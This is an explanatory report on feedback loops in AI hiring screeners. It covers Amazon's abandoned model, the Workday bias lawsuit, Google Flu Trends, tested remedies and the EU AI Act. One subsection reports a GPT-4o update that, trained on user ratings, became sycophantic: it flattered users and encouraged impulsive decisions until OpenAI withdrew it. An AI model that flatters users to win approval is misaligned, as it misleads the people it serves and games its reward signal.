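Galdin and Silbert needed a measure of tailoring that would mean the same thing before and after ChatGPT. They ruled out training a model on successful applications from before ChatGPT, because the features that predicted success depended on how the market worked at the time. An employer that trains a screener on past hires builds a model with the same dependence.

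Such a screener, if the employer had trained it before April 2023 and left it unchanged, would have kept rewarding tailoring. Proposals from the platform's tool averaged 11.9 on Galdin and Silbert's scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations of the earlier scores. The screener would therefore have ranked many one-click proposals above careful ones that workers wrote themselves. A screener built on a language model could have favoured the one-click proposals even more, since the audits found a preference for AI-written text.

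Retraining would have corrected a model's outdated weight on good writing, but how quickly depends on the label. Employers changed their behaviour in the first month, mostly without waiting for the results of their hires, whereas a model needs new labels. Training on callbacks would have reflected the employers' scepticism within a few months, but training on completed jobs would have required enough jobs to finish first. On Freelancer.com, the platform's ranking did not use the text of proposals, so employers judged it for themselves. Where recruiters follow a screener's scores, the old weight would have faded more slowly.

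Dropping tailoring from the score can also disadvantage newcomers. Suppose, as an invented example, that tailoring and reputation each correlate 0.25 with good work and are unrelated to each other. The employer interviews the top quarter of applicants by score, and a newcomer's reputation is one standard deviation below average. Then a writing tool makes tailoring uninformative.

| Screener | Weight on tailoring | Weight on reputation | Validity | Tailoring a newcomer needs for an interview |
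|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 2.0 standard deviations above average |
| After, unchanged | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 2.0 standard deviations above average |
| After, retrained | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | No amount is enough |

Retraining improves validity from 0.18 to 0.25, but newcomers can no longer get an interview. Reputation is now the only feature that counts, although its weight has not risen. If the two features had overlapped, its weight would have risen as well.

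Reputation is sensible to reward because it records how previous clients judged a worker's performance. But only people who get hired receive reviews, so a screener that relies more on reputation starts another feedback loop. It could censor newcomers, as in Chien and colleagues' simulations. In an ordinary company without public reviews, a retrained screener would rely more on whatever else in the file still predicted its label, such as the names of previous employers or universities.

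## Case reports from systems in use

The Freelancer.com records show how human readers reacted when a proxy lost its value. There is much less evidence about screening software in use. No case below documents the whole feedback loop in hiring, which would require showing that a screener rewarded a surface feature, that it later learned from its own selections, and that its weight on the feature changed as a result.

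Some of these cases are also better documented than others. OpenAI has explained one of its own mistakes, and LinkedIn's engineers have described how they trained their rankings. Outside researchers measured the errors in Google's flu estimates, and an economist tested a résumé-screening model inside a company. Public knowledge of Amazon's recruiting model comes mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to a journalist. The claims about Workday's software are allegations in a lawsuit, and no court has decided whether they are true.

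### Amazon's experimental model

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. In 2014, Amazon's engineers began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. They built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Those résumés had come in over ten years, mostly from men.

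The models learned to give little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. According to one of the five, the models favoured candidates who described themselves with verbs more often found on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

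A skill that nearly every applicant lists is of little use to a model trained to tell applicants apart, however necessary it is for the job. Verbs vary much more, but the choice between "executed a database migration" and "ran a database migration" is a surface feature, because both describe the same work. The word "women's" does convey a fact about the applicant, but not one that matters for writing software.

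Some terms would also have looked informative by chance. If one in a thousand did, each model would have picked up about 50 of them. Dastin's sources said that problems with the data often led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random by the end. Gender bias was therefore only one of the reasons Amazon gave up.

Amazon edited the models to treat the terms it had noticed as neutral, but this did not rule out other ways the models could disadvantage women. Deleting names and pronouns from online biographies had a similar limit. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

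Accounts conflict on how Amazon used the tool. The company told Reuters that it "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked. The tool could have created a feedback loop only if recruiters followed its recommendations, because otherwise it could not have changed whom Amazon hired.

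Dastin also leaves open which outcome the models were trained to predict. If they learned what a typical past applicant looked like, they would have favoured men's phrasing simply because most applicants were men. If they learned to distinguish successful from unsuccessful applicants, the majority of men would not have been enough to produce the bias. Men would also have had to succeed more often than women, or the pattern would have had to arise by chance.

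Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, argues that hiring tools like Amazon's create runaway feedback loops. In her account, a model favours people from groups that a company already treats well, which makes them more likely to be hired. They are then more likely to succeed because the workplace is less hostile to them, so the next set of training data is more biased than the last. The problem would remain even if an employer trained its screener on accurate performance records, because the hostile workplace would have affected performance.

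Gebru argues that such tools would create this loop, but doesn't measure whether Amazon's did. Dastin describes models trained on a decade of old résumés and does not report that Amazon updated them on their own selections. The case is decent evidence that a résumé model can learn to reward phrasing, but it doesn't show proxy drift.

### What Derek Mobley alleges about Workday

Derek Mobley's lawyers later cited the Amazon story in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software handles job applications for many large employers. In Winston Cooks' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they describe Amazon's past applicants as mostly white men and, a paragraph later, as all white men. Dastin reported only that most were men.

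Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that employers rejected him every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection 55 minutes later. Such a quick reply suggests automation, but not necessarily a model that learns, since a fixed rule about a required qualification could reject someone just as fast.

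Two paragraphs of the complaint describe something close to a feedback loop. Mobley alleges that Workday bases its recommendations on the interest its clients have shown in certain types of candidate. He also alleges that if the software detects that a client disfavours members of a protected group, it recommends them to that client less often. He makes both claims "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believes them but lacks direct knowledge.

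If the allegation were true, Workday would be running a separate adaptive system for each client. If a client rejected older applicants, its system would show it fewer of them, and the client's later choices would then appear to confirm the preference.

The complaint also defines "AI drift" as a change in an AI system's behaviour over time, often because its data change. It quotes a technology website's warning that a hiring system might start to favour certain demographic groups. But it gives no measurements from Workday's software, such as a comparison of scores from two years. Its examples of proxies are postcodes, colleges and group memberships, not layout or writing style.

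### What the court has decided

The rulings so far have decided whether the case can go ahead, not whether the allegations are true. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's federal disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge must accept the plaintiff's plausible factual allegations as true.

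Workday argued that if its software catered to each employer's preferences, as Mobley alleged, then he had not identified a specific practice to challenge. Lin disagreed. She found it plausible that the tools had a common component that discriminated, because so many employers in different industries had rejected him. But Workday's argument points to a difficulty with adaptive systems, because a screener that learns something different from every employer is harder to examine as one system, even if the same learning procedure causes all the problems.

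In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin linked the allegation about learning from clients to a specific product, Workday Assessment Connector. Mobley alleges that the algorithms behind it learn only from a company's current employees, which resembles how pymetrics built the models that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday's lawyers said at a hearing that the Connector only links to AI features from other companies, but Lin noted that they had offered no evidence for this.

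In its answers to the plaintiffs' questions, Workday described another feature, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job post and the application, compares the two lists, and reports the match on a scale from "strong" to "low". A feature like this could work without learning from an employer's choices. Tailored applications might still score higher if the feature recognised skills more reliably when applicants used the job post's own words.

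The 2025 order let Mobley's lawyers notify applicants aged 40 or over who had used the platform since September 2020 and invite them to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court for class status on claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, they argue that three features rely on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic across employers. The plaintiffs now have reason to emphasise what the tools have in common, because a court cannot easily decide millions of applicants' claims together if the software treated each employer's applicants differently.

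Workday filed its opposition on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the group of 15,000. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's argument that clients configure the platform differently and make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. Workday also says that most clients never used the skills-matching feature. It says that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post about the filings. Workday denies discriminating and says that its software considers only qualifications for the job.

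As of mid-November 2026, Lin had not ruled on the request to break up the group, and she had scheduled a hearing on class status for March 2027. According to HR Dive, Workday has also argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin concluded in her 2024 order that it does.

Even if the plaintiffs win, the case might reveal little about drift. They need to show that a practice disadvantaged a protected group, and a screener that had never changed could also have disadvantaged that group.

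### Vendors' papers and regulators' audits

The LinkedIn papers described earlier were written by the engineers who built the rankings, so they are better evidence than the lawsuit that a hiring system has learned from recruiters' clicks and messages. Evidence of this learning does not establish whether it made the rankings favour well-presented profiles.

Regulators can demand more access than researchers usually get. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited suppliers of recruitment software and made almost 300 recommendations (*AI Tools in Recruitment*, 2024). Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and some inferred an applicant's gender or ethnicity from details such as their name. The findings concern how suppliers collected and used personal data. Like outsiders' tests of commercial personality-scoring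 tools, the audits did not follow one model through several rounds of training.

### A model that improved on the decisions it learned from

A model trained on human decisions can make better decisions than the humans did. Bo Cowgill tested this in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), using a model trained on a company's past decisions about applicants for white-collar jobs. In a field experiment, the company used the model to select new candidates, and the study compared them with candidates selected by the company's human screeners.

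The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer, 18% more likely to accept one, and more productive once hired. The improvement came mainly from applicants with unusual backgrounds, such as those from less prestigious universities or without an employee referral. A model that simply copied the firm's habits would probably have rejected many of these people.

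Cowgill attributes this to noise in the human decisions. Recruiters get tired, read applications in a hurry and disagree with one another, so two similar applicants may get different answers. A model that learns from thousands of decisions and applies the average standard to everyone removes some of this noise. But averaging does not remove a preference that most recruiters share, such as a liking for polished prose.

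Noise can also help correct a shared preference, because it gets some disfavoured applicants interviewed. In an invented example, recruiters prefer applicants from famous universities, but only 30% of them would pass an interview, compared with 40% of other applicants. Noise determines who gets interviewed within each group, so interviewees are typical of their group.

| Recruiters' decisions | Interviewed: famous university / others | Pass rate among those interviewed | Passes as a share of all applicants |
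|---|---|---|---|
| Completely consistent | 100% / 0% | 30% / unknown | 30% / 0% |
| Somewhat noisy | 80% / 20% | 30% / 40% | 24% / 8% |
| Very noisy | 55% / 45% | 30% / 40% | 16.5% / 18% |

A model that learns only from interviewed applicants can detect the recruiters' mistake with any amount of noise, given enough cases. A model that counts everyone without an interview as a failure, a practice Li and colleagues criticise, needs much more noise. It still ranks applicants from famous universities higher in the second row and reverses the ranking only in the third. With these pass rates, and with the two interview rates adding up to 100%, the ranking reverses when recruiters interview fewer than about 57% of the applicants they prefer.

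Cowgill reaches the same general conclusion with a theoretical model. In the model, an algorithm removes the bias in its training data only if the human decisions in that data were noisy enough. Otherwise it reproduces the bias or makes it worse.

His experiment is the strongest evidence that a model can learn from past decisions without entrenching them. But it covered only one company and tested a model trained on human decisions. When a model makes the selections, it applies the same rule every time, so later data lack the noise in human decisions that helped to train it. An employer that retrained the model on those selections could therefore lose the benefit.

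### Google Flu Trends

Researchers have traced more of the mechanism outside hiring. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. It was meant to be faster than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which collected reports from doctors and published its figures about two weeks late.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes a Google model that tracked flu through web searches. Its engineers chose the search terms, out of 50 million, that best matched only 1,152 data points from the CDC. Many terms matched because they were popular in winter, when flu is also common. The engineers removed some obvious ones, including searches about high-school basketball, but the remaining terms still partly tracked the season. When a new strain of H1N1 flu spread outside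 the usual season in 2009, the model missed it.

The basketball searches resemble the template in the opening example. They predicted flu well as long as flu arrived in winter, and they would have passed a test on a random sample of past weeks. Google removed those terms, as Amazon later did with "women's", but a model that selects from millions of terms can easily select others that carry the same incidental information.

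Google updated the model in 2009, but the estimates went wrong again in the opposite direction. From August 2011 they were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. At one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from the CDC's delayed reports was more accurate, and a combination of the two sources was better still, so the search data contained useful information.

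Lazer and colleagues think that changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause of the overestimates. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Someone with a cough might then search for flu because Google had suggested it. Flu searches could rise without more people being ill, and a model that relied on the old relationship between searches and illness would overestimate flu cases.

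Google's flu estimates are a well-documented case of a proxy losing accuracy, partly because of the company that relied on it. The case has no selection step like the one in hiring, because the estimates did not determine who would visit a doctor or whose illness the CDC would count. The CDC kept publishing figures that did not depend on Google, so outsiders could measure the error week by week. An employer has no equivalent source of outcomes for the people it rejects.

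### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how learning from users' reactions can shift a deployed system towards style. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

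In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that determine which answers training encourages. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are a reasonable proxy for quality because a thumbs-down often means that an answer was wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's tendency to agree with users.

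Recruiters' clicks could have the same role in hiring as these ratings. If a company adds clicks to its training labels, the model may become more accurate on average but also rely more on presentation.

OpenAI released the new version after its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy. The trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, which the new reward signal also measured.

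This account comes from OpenAI, which knew what it had changed and had little to gain from inventing such an embarrassing explanation. It is still only a partial account of the cause. The update combined several changes, including ones to the model's use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison that removed only the user ratings.

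OpenAI also withdrew the update before users' reactions to it could shape another round of training, so the case shows one step towards a style that users rewarded, but not amplification over several rounds. Users noticed the change within days because they could see the flattering answers. Similar drift in a hiring system could be harder to notice, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection and a recruiter may see only a shortlist of attractive, well-written résumés.

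### Public records on deployed hiring models

None of the hiring cases above includes measurements of how much weight successive versions of a deployed model gave to a surface feature. A vendor could run the matched-résumé test described earlier on every new version and publish the results without revealing the model itself.

Vendors have reasons not to publish case reports. Applicants could use the reports to improve their scores without improving their qualifications, competitors could learn how the product works, and rejected applicants could cite the reports in court. Amazon noticed bias in its hiring model by 2015, but the public learned of it three years later, from anonymous sources.

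Outsiders would struggle to build the record themselves, because vendors may not disclose updates and one product may behave differently for each client. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and results from testing one client's settings might not apply to another's.

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose internal records, but few applicants have sued over screening software. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that many applicants do not know that employers use it. Even when applicants do sue, the company may have kept the scores but not the old models, which nobody could then rerun on matched applications.

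The weight given to polished prose is also harder to record in modern screeners that use language models. In the linear example it was a single number, but a language model has no separate setting for it, and the effect of polished prose on its scores may depend on the job, the prompt and the rest of the résumé. An employer could therefore have complete technical records of every update and still not know how that effect had changed, unless it had tested for this each time.

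## Remedies that have been tested, and what the law requires

Exploration has been tested on real hiring records more thoroughly than any other remedy for a screener that learns from its own selections. It means interviewing some people because the employer knows little about applicants like them. Their results fill the gaps in the training data that cause censoring. Employers can also test each new version before release, change how the model trains, or monitor it in use, but the evidence for these measures comes mostly from audits and laboratory work.

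### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

Li and colleagues compared a company's recruiters with two models that chose from the same 39,947 applications, which arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. Both models began with the same logistic regression, trained on the 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Each month, the models picked as many people as the recruiters had, and they retrained after every 100 applicants.

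The updating model chose the people with the highest predicted chance of a hire. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B, where B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's recorded features, x̄ is the average applicant's, and V measures how much evidence the training data contain about each feature. B is large for people with traits that are rare in the training data. In an invented example with a single yes-or-no feature and 2,500 people in the data, the next applicant with the trait gets a bonus of 0.39 if 25 of those people have it, and 0.12 if 250 do. As outcomes for people with the trait come in, the bonus shrinks and the model relies more on those outcomes.

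| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Updating model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. The updating model chose better than the recruiters by the company's own standard, but it more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring model more than doubled that share, although nobody had instructed it to seek diversity.

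Li and colleagues' 2020 working paper included a model that stayed fixed after its first training, but their journal article gives no results for one. The article therefore doesn't show whether retraining helped or hurt the updating model. They saw no sign that either model in the article learned during the 16 months. The updating model's estimated yield (the share of interviewees hired) seemed to fall until it matched the other model's, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a trend.

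### Outcomes that nobody observed

The models often chose people whom the recruiters had rejected, so nobody knows how those people would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

The simplest comparison looked only at people who were interviewed. The researchers built a third model to imitate the recruiters' preferences, then compared the interviewees it ranked in the top half with those the updating model ranked in the top half. The company hired 16.7% of the people who were only in the updating model's top half, and 7.5% of those who were only in the imitation's. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, whose most useful work may have been removing hopeless candidates before the interviews.

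The second method, inverse propensity weighting, produced the yields in the table. Suppose recruiters interviewed 10 of 50 applicants with a certain record, and the company hired four of the ten. Each interviewee then counts as five applicants, giving an estimate of 20 hires if all 50 had been interviewed. This works if recruiters had no useful information beyond the record. That is plausible here, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw much the same data as the researchers. However, they could see the name of a university, while the models had only its rank and type.

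The third method relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much stricter than others. If the strict recruiters had been using private information well, their interviewees should have done better, but they did not.

Random assignment also identifies marginal applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the updating model and 5.6% of those with low scores. For the exploring model, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. Both differences favour the models, but chance could easily have produced either. Marginal applicants are not the people a model would rank first, so these figures don't contradict the main result, but they do mean that the estimate of a near-tripled yield depends heavily on the weighting.

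The replay also limited what the models could learn, because a model could add an outcome to its training data only if the real recruiters had interviewed the same person. In live use, each model would have received outcomes for everyone it selected.

Whether someone is hired is still a manager's decision, and few records included later job performance. Among 180 employees with performance ratings, those recruiters would have preferred were less likely to get the top rating. The models' scores were weakly and positively associated with ratings, but most of these associations were too uncertain to rely on.

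### When a group's prospects change

Since the real data showed no learning, Li and colleagues simulated a large change. They altered the records so that Black applicants' chances of being hired rose during 2018 until the company would have hired all of them. They then scored the people who applied in early 2019 with each model as it stood at different dates in 2018. Because the applicants stayed the same, any change in the selection came from the model.

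The exploring model soon chose Black applicants almost exclusively. The updating model did the same much later, because it had selected so few Black applicants for interviews that it rarely received data on a successful one. A fixed model could not have adapted. When the researchers instead made a group's prospects worse, the exploring model drastically cut the number of minority applicants it chose.

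Of the hiring studies, this one comes closest to testing a remedy for proxy drift, because the meaning of a recorded feature changed and one model adapted sooner. But that feature was race, and the company's software had already removed most formatting, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about style. Exploration could correct a preference for a template only if the system recorded which applicants used it. It would also reward any rare presentation, good or bad. An unusual type color, for example, would earn a bonus until enough of the applicants who used it had failed their interviews.

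Exploration does not correct biased labels either. If interviewers favour polished speakers, interviewing a wider range of people produces more labels with the same bias.

This approach may lower the yield in the short run. The five-point gap between the models was not statistically significant, but it would come to about 114 hires over the 2,275 interviews in the test period. A quota did worse in this setting. When the researchers made the updating model match the applicant pool's racial mix in every batch of 100, its yield fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The quota required roughly one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch, regardless of how many strong candidates the batch contained.

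Employers with several interview rounds could spend less on exploration by holding the cheaper rounds first. In *Making the Cut* (2019), Schumann, Lang and colleagues designed algorithms for this and tested them in simulations using records from a large American graduate programme in computer science. The algorithms made better selections than the existing process or used less of the budget.

### Matched applications before every update

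A release test can stop a new version before it affects anyone. The employer keeps a fixed set of applications that present the same facts in different ways, and tests every new model, prompt or cut-off on them.

A test for style preference should give one candidate in each pair a polished version of their application and the other a plain version, then swap the styles. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the winner changes. Rewriting both applications in the same style is not enough, because it can miss a consistent preference for that style.

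The linear example from the theory section shows how this relates to the weight on style, assuming that polished versions are one standard deviation above plain ones and that the pairs are drawn at random from the applicant pool.

| Weight on style | Flips when both get the same rewrite | Flips when the versions are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.035 | 0% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 0% | 10% |
| 0.14 | 0% | 21% |
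| 0.28 | 0% | 44% |

If the employer will tolerate a true flip rate of up to 5%, it should set the limit for passing the test below 5%, because a bad version can pass by chance on a limited set of pairs. With 400 pairs, a reasonable rule is to pass a version with at most 12 flips, or 3%. A version with a true rate of 5% then has less than a 4% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 2% passes about 94% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the same protection requires a limit of one flip, and the version with a true rate of 2% would fail more than half the time.

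The 5% figure is only an illustration, and a copywriting job might justify a higher one. Many language models could not meet it now. In Chen and Xiao's audit, every language model had a flip rate above 28% even when both candidates got the same rewrite. Before attributing flipped decisions to style, the employer should score some unchanged applications twice to see how many decisions flip at random. Averaging several scores per application would reduce that noise.

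This test catches a rise in the model's weight on any style in the set, including one caused by a vendor's replacement model. It misses styles that nobody thought to include, and it misses cases where a template stops indicating ability but the model's weight on it stays the same. A vendor that obtains the applications can also tune the model to pass.

Scoring 400 pairs in two arrangements takes 1,600 scores, which software can easily produce. Most of the work is in writing realistic applications for each type of job and checking that no rewrite has added or lost a fact. The published audits measured sensitivity only at single points in time, so the test's effect on drift is unknown.

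### Later applicants and random ones

An employer needs outcomes from after the training period to check whether a screener still predicts good work, and can't check this with a fixed set of invented applications. Li and colleagues tested their models on later outcomes because this resembles how a firm would use them.

In the linear example, the updated weights would perform better on a random held-out sample from the unusual quarter, but the old weights would perform better on a sample from the next quarter, with a validity of 0.40 against 0.33. But waiting for the later sample delays every update, and it doesn't help if the correlation lasts through the test quarter and fades afterwards.

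Small employers have a further difficulty because they hire few people. With 37 hires in a quarter, about the number at the company Li and colleagues studied, the sampling error of a correlation near 0.40 is about 0.14, so a drop from 0.40 to 0.33 would be hard to detect.

Testing on later hires also doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because the screener helped choose those hires. An employer can avoid this by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants regardless of their scores and hiding the scores from the interviewers. These applicants' results show how the screener performs on people it would have rejected, and can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified.

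Collecting data through random interviews reduces the number of hires. Suppose an employer with 2,275 interviews gave 5% of them, or 114, to random applicants. If it hired 5% of random applicants and 32% of the screener's choices, those interviews would produce about six hires instead of 36. Six hires might be enough to reveal a screener that had gone badly wrong, but too few to measure a moderate preference for style. A group that made up 1% of applicants would get about one of the random interviews. The exploring model's bonus addresses this by directing interviews towards rare groups, though only groups that the recorded features can distinguish.

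### Removing style from the data

The most direct training remedy is to delete surface features before the model processes them. If every application reaches the model as the same list of fields, the model can't give layout any weight, regardless of what happened last quarter. But the list may leave out real evidence.

Phrasing is harder to standardise. An employer could have a language model rewrite every application in one neutral style, but would then need to check each rewrite for added or lost facts.

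Deleting a feature can also change how a model uses the remaining ones. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, and the White share fell from 33% to 23%. Without the race field, Asian applicants' data no longer included a very common trait, so the model treated their education and work history as more unusual and gave them larger bonuses. It also gave them more credit for attending a highly ranked university. The estimated yield fell only slightly.

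An employer that removed layout could see similar side effects. If the template had come mainly from one university, the model might shift the weight it gave the template to the university's name.

### Penalising a known shortcut

Some methods leave the feature in the data and train the model to rely on it less. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) tested one such method on two small language models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. The tasks did not involve hiring, but one of the planted shortcuts was pure formatting, with negative film reviews all in capitals and positive ones all in lower case.

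Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% when no training examples followed this pattern to 49.0% when 99% did. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Singh planted a second shortcut by starting each review with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" according to its sentiment. The third shortcut occurs naturally in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, because this is more likely to be true when the sentences share many words.

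Singh's diagnostic uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. One probe learns to detect the right answer and another the shortcut. Each defines a direction in the space of activations. The diagnostic measures the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are parallel. The remedy adds a penalty during training when the activations along the two directions vary together.

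Singh compared the penalty with Just Train Twice, a method that trains a model, finds its mistakes on the training data, and gives those examples five times the weight in a second round of training. The table shows accuracy when the model can't rely on the shortcut, after training on data in which 99% of examples followed it.

| Shortcut and model | No remedy | Penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
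| Capitals, Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals, Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker label, Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker label, Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Shared words, Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Shared words, Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

(Llama's 69.6% is higher than the 49.0% above because these models trained on five times as much data.)

The penalty helped with capitals and shared words. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four cases, which is odd for separate training runs on different tasks, and the comparison used one random seed. Someone should repeat the comparison before an employer relies on these figures.

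The diagnostic can also give a low reading when a shortcut matters. For the speaker label, the measure was close to zero (0.007 for Llama), which Singh takes to mean that the shortcut did little harm. But Llama was still 14 points more accurate with the helpful label than without it.

### Why someone usually has to name the shortcut

Singh had to know which examples were in capitals before training the shortcut probe. The group-balanced retraining described earlier needs the same kind of label. The prompts and majority votes that reduced self-preference targeted a bias that researchers had already measured.

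This knowledge has to come from outside the training data, because a shortcut can fit the data as well as the intended rule does. It could come from a person's judgement that layout is irrelevant, or from data collected in a period when the correlation was different.

Just Train Twice is designed to work even when nobody has identified the shortcut. It uses the first model's mistakes to find examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In hiring, one such example would be an applicant who succeeded without the template. The method fails when the shortcut predicts the training labels so well that the first model makes too few mistakes to learn from. On the reviews in capitals, Llama made only 7 mistakes in 10,000 training examples. A feedback loop in hiring could cause the same problem by leaving fewer successful applicants without the template in the records.

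### Drift that monitors miss

Monitoring software commonly tracks the mix of incoming applications and the model's accuracy, but both can look normal while the model gives increasing weight to style.

A stable mix of applications is no evidence about the weight the model puts on style. How informative accuracy is depends on the labels. The table below applies the recursion from the theory section to recruiters who have a slight taste for style (b = 0.10) and follow the score to a fair degree (λ = 0.6). The applicants never change, and the weight on competence evidence stays at 0.40. "Agreement" is the correlation between the scores and the recruiters' shortlisting decisions, and "validity" is the correlation between the scores and actual performance.

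| Updates so far | Weight on style | Agreement with shortlisting | Validity | Flips in the swap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 30% |
| Many | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 34% |

The screener is becoming worse at finding good workers, but recruiters' choices are shifting along with the screener's. A dashboard that measured accuracy by who gets shortlisted would therefore show an improvement at every update.

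Even with correct labels, an employer can miss the problem while the shortcut still works. In Singh's task with shared words, heavy bias in the training data raised Llama's accuracy to 95.8% on examples where the shortcut gave the right answer, but its accuracy on a balanced set was 81.1%. An employer whose recent applicants all resembled the first set would see only the higher figure.

The swap test would detect the problem at the first update in this example. Performance ratings from managers who had never seen the applications would show the 0.05 drop in validity only after many hires. An employer could run the swap test monthly as well as before each release, in case someone changes a prompt or a vendor replaces a model without notice.

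### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Most duties for such systems were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for employment.

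Article 15(4) of the Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Vendors must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. A screener that trains on its own shortlists seems to fall within this wording. The rule less clearly covers a fixed language model whose prompt gets new examples every quarter, because the model itself doesn't learn. A preference for a template might also not count as bias if it affected all legally protected groups equally, though Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life.

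Article 43(4) requires a vendor to repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the vendor determined them in advance and described them in the original documentation. For hiring software, the vendor generally carries out the assessment itself.

This exemption could make shortcuts easier or harder to detect, depending on what the vendor writes in its plan. If the plan specifies only "quarterly retraining on recent outcomes", it might cover an update that triples the weight on style. If it also limited the flip rate, exceeding that limit would clearly show that the system had moved outside the plan.

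Article 72 requires vendors to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, so it is the provision most likely to reveal a shortcut between assessments. But it doesn't require them to test for the effect of presentation. A vendor could monitor agreement with recruiters, see the rising figures in the table above, and miss the shortcut.

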